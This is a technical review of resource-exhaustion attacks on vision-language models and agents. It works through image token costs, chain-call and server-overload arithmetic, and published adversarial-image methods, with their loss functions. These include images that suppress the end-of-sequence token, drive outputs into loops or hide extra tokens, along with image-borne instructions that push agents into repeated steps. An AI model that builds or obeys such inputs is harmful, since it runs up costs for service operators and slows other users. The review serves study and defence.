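# Resource exhaustion in vision-language models through images: endless outputs, chained calls and costly image searches

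## What an image costs a vision-language system, and how that cost can be abused

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and read the screen for programs that operate a computer. These jobs use processor time, memory and electricity, in amounts that depend heavily on the input. Resource exhaustion means deliberately exploiting this by supplying an input that makes the system do far more work than the request is worth, until the service slows down or the bill rises.

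*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks, distinguishes them from the better-known ones that draw harmful text or private data out of a model. Resource consumption attacks reduce throughput and raise costs, though the model's answer may be harmless. Images deserve separate treatment because an attacker can use them to influence a model in two ways, through faint changes to the pixels and through text that the model can read in the picture, and because many services accept images from strangers.

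### From upload to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and providers usually bill by the token. An image has to become tokens too. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images to its Claude models, describes a simple rule. Claude divides the picture into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and each square counts as one visual token. An image therefore takes

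⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels comes to 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens, reading it costs about half a cent. Recent Claude models shrink any picture that would exceed 4,784 tokens, so even a 4K screenshot costs only about two cents.

Other companies count differently. OpenAI counts squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, for its GPT-6 Astra model, multiplies the total by 1.2. Google's Gemini guide, *Media resolution*, ties the count to a quality setting that the developer chooses.

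| Model | Tokens for a square image about 1,000 pixels wide | Most tokens one image can take |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later (Anthropic) | 1,296 | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,229 | 36,000 |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | 1,120 at the default setting | 2,240 |

The large figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from its default setting, which keeps a picture at its original size and rejects it only above 30,000 squares, roughly 5,500 pixels on each side. A developer can instead select the "high" setting, which caps the picture at 3,000 tokens, a twelfth as much. Sending huge pictures is a crude way to raise somebody's costs, and it is easy to control because a service can calculate the number of visual tokens from the picture's dimensions before running the model.

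*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages in which a model answers. In prefill, the model reads the whole input, image and text together. In decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. Hardware can process input tokens in parallel but must produce output tokens in sequence, so an output token generally takes much more time than an input token.

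Decoding stops when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a special token that ends its answer, or when the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the service allows in one answer. At every position, the model assigns the end-of-sequence token a probability, as it does every other token, and that probability depends partly on the image. An image that keeps this probability low makes the answer longer, up to the output cap.

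The system also stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, takes up memory on the graphics processor, grows with each token of the answer and stays there until the answer ends. A runaway answer therefore holds memory that other people's requests on the same machine could have used.

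Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* that, in the open models they examined, the energy and time needed to produce an answer both rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens written. This simplifies the attacker's task, because they can increase both by making the answer longer instead of targeting either directly.

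Researchers express the result as an amplification factor, the resources used by the attacked request divided by those used by the matching normal one. The factor depends on which resource is measured. Suppose that a 1,296-token image normally gets a 50-token caption, and that an altered copy makes the model keep generating until it reaches a cap of 1,024 tokens, the value in Anthropic's sample code. The amplification factor is about 20 in output tokens but about 1.7 in total tokens, because the model has to process the image in both cases. The cap also means that no image could push the output-token factor above about 20 for that request.

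### Where agents and image searches add to the bill

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. Each model call, together with the tool use that follows, is one step. Every step requires a new prefill and more decoding, and the input tends to get longer as the work goes on. Anthropic notes that each request in an agent workflow resends the full conversation history, which may include images from earlier turns.

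Visual tokens add up quickly for an agent that works from screenshots. On recent Claude models, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 2,691 visual tokens. Suppose the agent adds one screenshot to each request and never drops an old one. Over ten requests, the model receives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 screenshots, including repeats, or about 148,000 visual tokens. Uploading each file once and referring to it by an identifier makes the requests smaller, but the model still receives the images as input. Caching can make the repeated input cheaper, and a developer can delete old screenshots. A count of the model's tokens also leaves out the resources used by tools, which may run code, fetch web pages or call a paid service.

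Many systems also search a collection of stored images or scanned pages before the model answers. They convert each item and the query into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. Comparing the query with every stored embedding would be slow in a large collection. A vector index is a data structure that finds the closest embeddings while skipping most of these comparisons, as long as the queries and stored items are of the kind its designers expected.

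Some systems use late interaction, which stores many embeddings for each page or image and compares each with every part of the query. This can find a small detail on a crowded page, but it takes far more comparisons. Checking 100 pages takes 100 comparisons with one embedding per page, but two million with 1,000 embeddings per page and a query in 20 parts. The system then usually gives the best matches to the model as additional images. Five pages at Claude's highest resolution add nearly 24,000 tokens to the input.

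### Three routes for an attack, and two ways to put it in an image

Resource use can therefore grow out of control at three points. In an endless output, the image keeps the model from ending its answer, so a single request runs until it reaches the output cap. In chained calls, the image leads an agent to take step after step. Each answer may have an ordinary length, so an output cap, which applies to one answer at a time, does not stop the chain. Zhang and colleagues point out that resource use in agents can accumulate across tool calls, memory updates and exchanges between agents while the final output still looks normal.

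A search attack uses up computation mostly outside the model. The attacker submits a query image, or plants an image in the collection, so that finding the nearest items takes many more comparisons than usual. The database does this work, possibly before the model has written any tokens, and none of it counts toward a token limit. An incident can also combine more than one of these routes, for example when an agent repeats a computation-heavy search at every step.

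An image can carry the attack as an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to its pixels that alters the model's behaviour. Ni and colleagues limit the change in each colour value to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture looks much the same. Attackers normally find these changes using gradients, which show how a slight change in each pixel would shift the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this white-box access, and they call access without the weights black-box access. An attacker with only black-box access to the target can build the image on an openly available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

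Ni and colleagues separate building such an image from using it. The attacker needs gradients only to build the image, which they do on their own hardware, and then submits the finished image through the ordinary upload form. The computation spent on building it is worthwhile only if the attacker uses the image, or close variants of it, many times.

The other carrier is the image-borne instruction, or visual prompt injection, which is readable text or another command in the image that the model may obey. For example, a line of small print in a screenshot can tell an agent to check one page after another. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the model's weights, but the attack works only if the model reads the text and follows it as an order instead of treating it as part of the picture. Such instructions suit chained calls particularly well because an agent's next action depends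 on what it has just read.

Some experiments do not separate the effect of the image from that of the text. Ni and colleagues, for instance, optimise the user's visible text prompt together with the pixels, so their main results apply to the combination. Much of the remaining evidence does not involve images. Zhang and colleagues find that the literature concentrates on text models and on a fairly small set of open ones, and that commercial systems are harder to study. A successful text attack shows that a model or an agent can be made to use excessive resources, but not whether an image could have the same effect.

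### Who loses, and who pays

Denial of service means making a system slow or unavailable for its legitimate users. Denial of wallet means running up a victim's metered bill, whether or not the service goes down. The same image can do either by causing long answers. These keep other requests waiting on a machine with little spare capacity. A cloud service that adds capacity automatically may still reply promptly to everybody, but the charges mount.

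Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on pricing. Ni and colleagues consider theirs most relevant to subscriptions, free quotas, fixed prices, internal tools and shared services, where the sender of an expensive request does not pay its full extra cost. Under a flat rate, the provider pays the difference. Under fully metered pricing, the sender pays for every token, so the attack may do little more than raise the attacker's own bill. This is a serious objection because it rules out the simplest scenario, in which a customer uploads a malicious picture to a metered account.

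It does not remove the others, since the sender and the payer are often different people. A company may offer the public a free assistant while paying a model provider by the token, so the company pays for the images that strangers upload. With agents, an attacker can place an image on a web page without having an account with the service. If a victim's agent comes across the image, the victim pays for each step that follows.

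Metering also does not always protect other users, because an attacker who is willing to pay can still occupy machines that other customers share. Usage limits can also do harm. OpenAI counts image tokens toward an account's tokens-per-minute limit, so an application that serves all its users through one account could exhaust it and have to turn people away, even though OpenAI's servers are under no strain.

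This kind of overload can happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Its launch in January 2025 drew heavy traffic, its operator had underestimated the resources the reasoning would require, and disruptions followed. The survey's source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the account is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It also concerns text rather than images. But an attacker would try to create the same pressure, with many long answers competing for limited capacity.

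### Early work and the names for the problem

Attacks that raise a model's energy use and response time are older than today's vision-language models. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues presented sponge examples, inputs that do this by increasing a neural network's internal activity. In 2022 Chen and colleagues presented NICGSlowDown, which targets small image-captioning networks. It alters a picture to make the end-of-sequence token and the other tokens of the normal caption less likely, so the caption runs longer. Gao and colleagues argued that this method would not carry over directly to modern models, which generate words partly at random and so give an attacker no fixed caption to work against. Their Verbose Images (2024) adapted the idea to vision-language models by making the end-of-sequence token less likely at every position.

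Later attacks lengthen answers in different ways. Zhang and colleagues sort them into two groups based on whether the additional text still serves the original task and whether the model is still on its way to a normal stop. In overthinking, the output stays on topic and will end, but it is padded with redundant reasoning or needlessly elaborate description. In unbounded drift, the task no longer reliably governs what the model writes, the model no longer stops in the normal way, or both. Typical signs are repetitive loops and text that keeps extending itself. Length alone does not determine the group, so a 3,000-token inventory of every object on a shelf would still be overthinking, and a phrase that repeats without end is drift from its first few repetitions.

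The boundary is less firm in practice. The survey lists Verbose Images under overthinking, but Gao and colleagues designed part of their method to make it hard for the model to settle on a coherent output, which seems closer to drift. Zhang and colleagues classify mixed cases by whatever mainly keeps the text going. The distinction is still useful for defending a system, because software that looks for repetition may catch a loop but miss a fluent description that goes on too long. A resource-intensive image search fits neither group, because the distinction covers only generated text.

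Security practitioners use a broader term, unbounded consumption. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on large language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as an application allowing users "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of a model. This can lead to denial of service, financial loss, degraded service and the theft of a model by copying its behaviour. Model theft has little to do with images that exhaust resources, but two other items on the page fit them well. One is denial of wallet, which OWASP describes as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing. The other is resource-intensive queries, which are individual requests that are unusually demanding.

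OWASP's 2026 edition, published in August, moved the category from tenth place to sixth. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new text shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, the gap between what an attacker spends and what the victim spends. The text lists multimodal requests and chains of tools among the things that multiply the cost of a single input. The security-testing firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) likewise reports that agents can turn one request into many operations. The higher rank is weak evidence about images in particular, because the category also covers causes as different as stolen credentials and ordinary floods of text requests. Invicti also reports that a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest.

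## What calculation predicts about loops, chains and overloaded servers

Anyone with a price list and a few response times can estimate much of the damage from an attack before running it. The arithmetic is simple for a single long answer, an agent's chain of calls and a server that many people share. But each calculation also needs a number that only an experiment can provide, such as how many steps an agent will take.

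### A single answer

The time a model needs for one answer is roughly

a + b × L

where a is the time for prefill, b is the time per output token and L is the number of output tokens. L cannot exceed the output cap, C, so for a picture of a given size no single call can take longer than about a + b × C.

Ni and colleagues measured this on BLIP-2, an older open model that normally captions a photograph in about eight words and 0.42 seconds. They varied the output cap while using their own attack, JPPO, which alters the image and the text prompt together.

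| Output cap (tokens) | Average answer (words) | Average time (seconds) | Time compared with a normal caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | 1.64 | 3.9× |
| 128 | 88 | 4.29 | 10× |
| 512 | 373 | 19.58 | 47× |
| 1,024 | 727 | 39.35 | 94× |

The model took about 0.05 seconds per word at every cap, so time grew in proportion to length. Even under the lowest cap, an attacked request took almost four times as long as a normal one, because the normal caption is so short. A cap gives less protection the further it sits above the length of the answers users need. Attacked answers also don't always reach the cap. Across the five models that Ni and colleagues tested with a cap of 512 tokens, only 5.6% of them did.

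The same reasoning gives a maximum price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page for its most capable model, lists a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer and a price of $50 per million output tokens. The longest possible answer therefore costs $6.40, 2,560 times as much as a 50-token caption. If an application sets its own limit of 1,024 tokens, the maximum falls to about five cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same token limit for that model, and the output price is also $50 per million, so the maximum is the same.

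The time such a long answer would take is harder to predict. Ni and colleagues stopped at 1,024 tokens. A model that has already written 100,000 has a much longer history to process for each new token, so the time per token would probably rise, although the price per token would not.

### A chain of calls

The output cap does not bound a whole chain of calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, work out the input cost of an agent that keeps every earlier tool result in its history. The first call reads the starting prompt, P tokens. The second reads the prompt and one result of T tokens, the third reads the prompt and two results, and so on. Over N calls, the total is

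N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows with the square of that number because the model rereads each result in every later call. The formula leaves out other additions to the history, such as the model's own messages.

Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,500, which is roughly what a recent Claude model uses for a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel screenshot and a little text. Over five calls, the model reads 5 × 2,000 + 10 × 1,500 = 25,000 tokens. Over 50 calls, it reads 50 × 2,000 + 1,225 × 1,500 = 1,937,500 tokens, so ten times as many calls require 77.5 times as much input. If each result were a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot, at 2,691 tokens, the total for 50 calls would be about 3.4 million tokens.

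Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the five calls cost $0.20 and the fifty calls cost $15.50. Prompt caching can lower this considerably, because the provider stores its work on the part of the input that stays the same and charges less when a later call reuses it. For Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the charge for storing input at 1.25 times the normal input price for a cache that lasts five minutes.

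The table below gives the input cost of the example chain. "Full caching" assumes that the provider stores each token once and that every later call reads it from the cache.

| Model | 5 calls | 50 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $0.20 | $15.50 | 77.5× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, full caching | $0.08 | $1.13 | 13.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $0.25 | $19.38 | 77.5× |
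| GPT-6 Astra, full caching | $0.12 | $2.81 | 24× |

Caching cuts the bill for a 50-call chain on Claude by 93%. It also makes the cost of a long chain more proportional to its length, because most of the remaining cost comes from storing each result once. Rereading old results still adds a cost that grows with the square of the number of calls, but at a much lower price. In this example, rereading old results doesn't cost as much as storing new ones until about the hundredth call.

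The saving depends on the cache staying valid. If every tool reply took more than five minutes, the provider would have to store the whole history again each time. The 50 calls would then cost $19.38 on Claude Fable 5.2, a quarter more than with no caching.

A chain of calls that keeps its full history eventually fills the context window, the largest input a model can accept. Recent Claude models accept a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token however long the request is. The example agent would reach that limit after 666 calls, having read about 333 million tokens. This would cost roughly $2,670 without caching and $76 with it. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices for requests above 272,000 tokens, which the example agent would pass at its 182nd call. An agent that shortens its history can stay below these thresholds, but it can also run for longer.

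Agents can also branch, and the amount of processing then depends on how many calls they start and how much history each call inherits. If each call starts three more, over five levels, and every call receives the results from its own path, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls and 881,000 input tokens. That is 35 times the input of the five-call chain. A limit on depth alone would not prevent this, because no path is longer than five calls.

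Dividing a fixed number of calls among separate histories reduces the total tokens read. Ten independent chains of five calls read 250,000 tokens, while one chain of fifty reads 1,937,500. Branching is expensive when it multiplies the calls. Anthropic reports that in its tests, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents, and in some cases more than a thousand. If a thousand subagents each ran the five-call chain, they would read 25 million tokens, which would cost $200 without caching, and they could all run at the same time.

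#### How far the chain formula matches real agents

Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured this build-up in a small test with text results, not images. An agent fetched a three-page document, and in some sessions the tool padded its results with 400 extra tokens each. With padding on every result, the second, third and fourth calls had 404, 812 and 1,214 more input tokens than the same calls in a normal session. With padding on only the first result, the excess stayed at about 404 tokens throughout. These are single sessions, and the team had to discard the token counts from two of its eight sessions, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction. It should hold for images too, since Anthropic bills screenshots returned by a tool as image input.

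The attacker does not control N, however, because the model may stop after any result. In the team's larger set of text experiments, all nine runs of the most direct attack on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, ended within two turns. The example agent would have read only 5,500 tokens by its second call. Attacks that began with small, harmless-looking results raised total input on the same model to an average of 386 times the first prompt, compared with 23 times for the direct attack.

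Such ratios can make an attack seem more expensive than it is, because a very short first prompt inflates them. The largest ratio in the study was 14,293, but the most expensive attack session that the team could price cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session.

An operator can also limit what the agent keeps. If the example agent drops each result after using it once, it reads 173,500 tokens over 50 calls, about an eleventh of the original total, and the squared term disappears. But the agent may need those results later. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. Agents that deleted old results completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider, while agents that kept short summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

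On a second group of tasks, in which each result repeated the important facts, keeping the full history made the average session 21% to 36% more expensive than deleting or summarising it, a far smaller difference than in the 50-call example. The measured cost includes output and counts cached input at its reduced price, so it is a better guide to ordinary sessions, while the formula is more useful for the rare chain that continues for many calls.

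### A shared server

Suppose that normal requests keep a shared server busy 80% of the time. An attacker then adds requests that make up a share s of the new total, and each takes m times as much processing time as a normal one. There are s/(1 − s) attack requests for every normal request, so the load becomes

0.8 × (1 + m·s/(1 − s))

The server is overloaded once this reaches 1, because work then arrives at least as fast as the server can complete it. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives

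m·s/(1 − s) = 0.25, or s = 1/(1 + 4m)

If attack requests take no more work than normal ones, m is 1 and the attacker must send 20% of all requests, which is an ordinary flood of traffic. If m is 5.2, 4.6% is enough. The share needed also depends heavily on spare capacity. With m still at 5.2, it is 16% on a server that is normally half busy, but only 1% on one that is normally 95% busy.

Ni and colleagues studied this case on a small server with four graphics processors, each running a complete copy of the model and taking requests from a shared queue in order of arrival. They tested JPPO and the older Verbose Images attack, which changes only the pixels, on photographs from two standard collections, COCO and ImageNet. In the table, m is a simple ratio of the average response times in their paper, and the next column applies the formula to it. The delay is the increase in the time within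 which 95% of normal requests finished, measured at the highest attack share the team counted as stable.

| Attack and model | Photographs | m | Overload share from the formula | Overload range in the paper | Delay to normal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL | COCO | 5.2 | 4.6% | 4–5% | 1.94× |
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL | ImageNet | 4.7 | 5.1% | 5–6% | 2.37× |
| JPPO, BLIP-2 | COCO | 47 | 0.53% | 0.50–0.75% | 55.9× |
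| JPPO, BLIP-2 | ImageNet | 37 | 0.68% | 0.50–0.75% | 58.8× |
| Verbose Images, Qwen2.5-VL | COCO | 2.4 | 9.6% | 9–10% | 1.82× |
| Verbose Images, Qwen2.5-VL | ImageNet | 2.3 | 9.8% | 9–10% | 1.73× |
| Verbose Images, BLIP-2 | COCO | 29 | 0.86% | 0.75–1.00% | 37.1× |
| Verbose Images, BLIP-2 | ImageNet | 23 | 1.09% | 1.00–1.25% | 35.2× |

All eight results fall within the published ranges, but this does not independently confirm the formula, because Ni and colleagues also calculated the load from average processing times. They labelled a server overloaded when the result reached 1, rather than observing when its queue grew out of control.

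The averages are somewhat uncertain. For JPPO on Qwen2.5-VL and COCO, the paper reports 6.60 additional processor-hours per 1,000 attack requests, but its response times imply about 5.4. Using the higher figure would lower the overload share from 4.6% to about 3.9%.

The delays, by contrast, were measured, and they show that users can face long waits well before the server is overloaded. They also differ much more between the models than the load does. On ImageNet, JPPO brought the Qwen2.5-VL server to a calculated load of 99.7%, and normal requests took 2.4 times as long. The BLIP-2 server's load was only 95%, but normal requests took 59 times as long. A likely reason is that BLIP-2's normal requests take about half a second and can end up waiting behind attack requests that take 20 seconds, while Qwen2.5-VL's normal requests are fairly slow even without an attack. The Qwen2.5-VL figures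 may also be too low for a sustained attack, because a queue so close to full load builds up slowly and each run measured only 5,000 requests.

The attacker needs to send very few requests. Qwen2.5-VL's normal load on this server was about 42 requests a minute, and 2.2 JPPO requests a minute were enough to push the calculated load above 100% on COCO. A larger service would require proportionally more. The team had switched off response caching, which can answer an identical request without rerunning the model, and continuous batching, which lets a processor work on several requests together, so the percentages do not apply directly to a commercial service that uses either.

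The greatest uncertainty is whether an attacker can achieve a high m on somebody else's model. The values in the table come from inputs that Ni and colleagues built with full access to the target model. When they sent JPPO inputs to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which they could not inspect, the median answer was only 1.07 times as long as normal. If processing time rose by the same proportion, the attacker would have to send 19% of all requests to overload a server at 80% load, almost as many as with ordinary pictures.

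## Experiments with full access to the model: images that keep it writing

An attacker can overload a shared server with few requests only if each one takes far more computation than a normal request. Between 2024 and 2026, five research teams with white-box access measured how much extra computation an altered image can cause in open vision-language models. A long answer in these tests shows that the model has the weakness, but not that an outsider could exploit a closed commercial service, where such images have so far had much weaker effects.

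The results apply more directly to companies that run open models themselves. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who downloads an open model, uses it to build the image and sends the image to a service that runs the same model or a closely related one. But most of the tests used small models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and only one team built images on a model as large as 32 billion.

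### From a longer answer to a change in the pixels

The attacker wants to increase N, the number of tokens in the answer. N is a whole number, and a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves it unchanged, so it has no useful gradient. Each team therefore chose a loss, a quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels and tends to fall as answers get longer.

The rest is a standard procedure called projected gradient descent. In each round, the attacker runs the model, calculates the loss and updates the picture:

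new image = clip(old image − α × sign(∇L))

Here L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the picture's colour values. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step, α, usually 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The clip function then pulls back any value that has moved more than a fixed distance, ε, from the original. Three of the attacks (Verbose Images, LingoLoop and JPPO) set ε to 8, or 8/255 if colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Several of the models shrink pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, which still leaves the attacker about 150,000 colour values to adjust.

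Random changes of the same size barely lengthen the answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from Alibaba, Fu and colleagues found that noise raised the average answer length from 67 tokens to 68, while their optimised images raised it to 1,020. A larger bound ε gives longer answers but makes the changes easier to see. Gao and colleagues tested Verbose Images on BLIP-2, whose captions normally have about 9 tokens, and the answers averaged 92 tokens at ε = 2, 227 at ε = 8 and 287 at ε = 32.

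### Holding back the end of the answer

The first of the three losses in Verbose Images is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token:

L₁ = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ

where eᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to this token at position i. The sum covers every position because the attacker cannot know in advance where the answer will stop.

Lowering L₁ may not be enough, because a model that begins with its usual short caption still tends to arrive at its usual stopping point. Gao and colleagues added two terms to push the model off that path:

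L₂ = Σ D(fᵢ, U)

L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; …; g_N]‖*

In L₂, fᵢ is the list of probabilities for every possible token at position i, and U is a list that gives every token equal probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two lists differ, so reducing L₂ makes the model less certain of each token. In L₃, gᵢ is the hidden state of token i, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The bars and star denote the nuclear norm of the matrix made from these lists, used here to estimate how varied they are. Because of the minus sign, reducing L₃ increases that variety. The full loss is a weighted sum of all three terms, with weights that change during optimisation.

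On BLIP-2 with photographs from COCO, L₁ alone produced answers of 119 tokens, L₂ alone 140 and L₃ alone 104, so the term aimed directly at the stop signal was not the strongest. Combining the terms produced answers of 227 tokens. The longer captions were also much less accurate, with the share of mentioned objects that did not appear in the picture rising from 12% to 52%.

Fu and colleagues refined the first of these ideas after noticing that models tend to stop at particular kinds of words. For each model, they collected answers to 10,000 photographs and sorted the end-of-sequence probabilities by the part of speech of the preceding token. The probability was much higher after punctuation than after adjectives, for example. LingoLoop uses these averages as weights:

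L_stop = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × eᵢ

The weight wᵢ is proportional to the average end-of-sequence probability after the part of speech that precedes position i. The attack therefore suppresses the end-of-sequence token most strongly where the model is most likely to stop.

Part-of-speech weights increased output length modestly. On 100 COCO photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a cap of 1,024 tokens, outputs averaged 844 tokens with equal weights and 927 with part-of-speech weights. Verbose Images reached only 328 on the same photographs, although it also suppresses the end-of-sequence token. Its two additional terms, which helped on BLIP-2, may have hindered it on this newer model.

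### Driving the text into a loop

LingoLoop's second loss encourages repetition:

L_rep = (λ/N) × Σ rₖ

where rₖ is the size of the hidden state of output token k, averaged over the model's layers, and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the term. Reducing L_rep shrinks the hidden states, which leaves less room for the text to vary. Verbose Images, by contrast, spreads the hidden states out, so the two attacks lengthen answers by pushing the model's internal activity in roughly opposite directions.

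Fu and colleagues supported the link between small hidden states and loops by mixing normal and attacked pictures in batches of 20. As the share of attacked pictures rose, the hidden states became smaller and less varied on average, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. This is weak evidence that small hidden states cause loops, because mixing any two groups that differ in both their hidden states and their answers would produce the same trend. Optimising the picture for L_rep alone is a better test, and it raised the average answer from 68 tokens to 562 without directly targeting the end-of-sequence token.

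The full attack raised the average output length on those photographs to the cap of 1,024. The main experiment used 200 photographs each from COCO and ImageNet. On the COCO photographs, four models produced outputs that averaged 7 to 15 times the normal length.

In LingoLoop's best-known result, the average answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 ImageNet photographs grew from 63 tokens to 23,055, or 367 times the normal length. LingoLoop built the images under a cap of 2,048 output tokens, then raised the cap to about 32,000 for the test. The average is roughly 70% of the higher cap, so some of the loops ended by themselves.

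Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, took a more direct approach, which they call RECITE. They write the beginning of a repetitive answer and adjust the picture until the model produces it. To make this target, they take the model's normal answer up to the first punctuation mark. They then either add its last word five more times or string together five copies of the whole phrase. The loss is

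L = Σ CE(Pᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the model's prediction for position i and Rᵢ represents the target token there. CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the prediction moves closer to the target. The target contains only a few repetitions, and the model continues the pattern.

The team attacked seven models with photographs from ImageNet. They counted a picture as successful if it led to a repetitive answer in a test limited to 500 tokens. Attacks meant to make the model repeat a word succeeded for 78% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the model, and those meant to make it repeat a phrase succeeded for 16% to 72%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the answers that repeated a word averaged more than 2,000 tokens on every model, compared with 34 to 197 normally.

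Those averages appear to leave out the pictures that failed. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 44% of the phrase-repeating pictures succeeded, yet the reported average output length is exactly 2,048. The abstract gives a 26-fold increase in response time, but in the experiments that figure is for output length. The largest increase in response time was 54-fold, on a LLaVA model.

#### Why repetition sustains itself

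To isolate the mechanism, Haoran Gao and colleagues also left the pictures unaltered and added the repeated words to the end of the user's text. LLaVA-7B produced endless output in 16% of cases with three repetitions of a word, 84% with five and 100% with ten. This test used text, but it suggests why a picture only has to start the loop, since each further repetition strengthens the pattern the model is continuing.

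The probabilities in the attacked answers fit this explanation. The repeated token remained the most likely choice at each step, and its lead over the next candidate grew. Raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens easier to select, therefore did little to break the loop. Of the word-repeating pictures that passed the 500-token test, 96% to 100% kept the model writing for the full 2,048 tokens.

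The effect of these images depends partly on the user's question. Fu and colleagues built images around one question about the image's content, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B always answered that question with text up to the cap of 2,048 tokens. When they reworded the question, the average fell to between 550 and 611 tokens, still at least four times the normal length. When they asked an unrelated question, about the largest ocean on Earth, the average answer was 158 tokens instead of 18. In another such case, the model correctly named Mercury as the planet closest to the Sun, but then added facts about the planet and ended by repeating the same few hashtags over and over.

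### Hiding the extra tokens

A user who sees the model repeating itself may cancel the request. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides the extra output. The model gives a normal answer, then keeps writing special tokens, which are control markers such as the one that opens a turn in a conversation. Chat software usually removes these before displaying the text, so the user sees only a delay, which might look like a slow connection.

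The scenario also differs from the others. The attacker publishes the picture online and waits for somebody else's system to use it, so they cannot know the question. For each picture, the team generated 60 questions, used 40 to build the attack and kept 20 for testing. The loss has three parts:

L_answer = (1/K) × Σ CE(zᵢ, rᵢ), for i from 1 to K

L_tail = (1/M) × Σ CE(zᵢ, s), for i from K + 1 to K + M

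L_end = (1/(K + M)) × Σ uᵢ, for i from 1 to K + M

The normal answer has K tokens, and rᵢ is the token at position i. The tail used in the optimisation has M = 1,024 tokens, and s is the chosen special token. At position i, zᵢ contains the model's raw scores for all tokens, and uᵢ is the score of the end-of-sequence token. L_answer preserves the normal answer, L_tail adds the repeated s, and L_end makes the model less likely to stop.

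On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average output rose from 80 tokens to 1,543, and 72% of answers reached the 2,048-token cap. The visible part doubled from 79 tokens to 160, so the extra output was not fully hidden, but an AI judge rated its quality about as highly as before. On Google's Gemma 3, the rating fell from 4.09 to 3.68 out of 5.

This evidence is narrower than the rest because the study used only ten photographs. The attack also needed a much looser bound, 64/255. That bound applied after the model's software had rescaled the picture, so it does not translate directly into changes in the original pixels. When Rui Zhang and colleagues tightened it to 8/255, no answer reached the cap, and the average output was 164 tokens. Ni and colleagues also found comparatively weak effects when they ran Hidden Tail at 8/255.

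### Changing the prompt along with the picture

JPPO, the attack behind the server calculations, gives the attacker control of the user's text as well. Its losses act on the model's state after it has read the picture and the prompt but before it begins to answer:

L_eos = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × qᵢ

L_align = (1/m) × Σ cos(vᵢ, pᵢ)

L_bot = MSE(ψ(Z), H) + 0.1 × Var(Z)

In L_eos, n is the number of input positions, qᵢ is the end-of-sequence probability at position i, and the weight wᵢ falls steadily from 10 at the start to 2 at the end. In L_align, vᵢ is the model's internal representation at the i-th of m image positions, and pᵢ is the matching part of the prompt's representation, resized to the same length. Their cosine (cos) is highest when they point in the same direction, so reducing L_align makes the image and prompt representations less similar.

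In L_bot, H stands for the model's hidden states and Z for a copy compressed to a tenth of their size. The function ψ expands Z again, MSE is the mean squared difference between the result and H, and Var is the variance of Z. Ni and colleagues included L_bot because it helped in practice, but they do not claim that it lengthens answers by itself.

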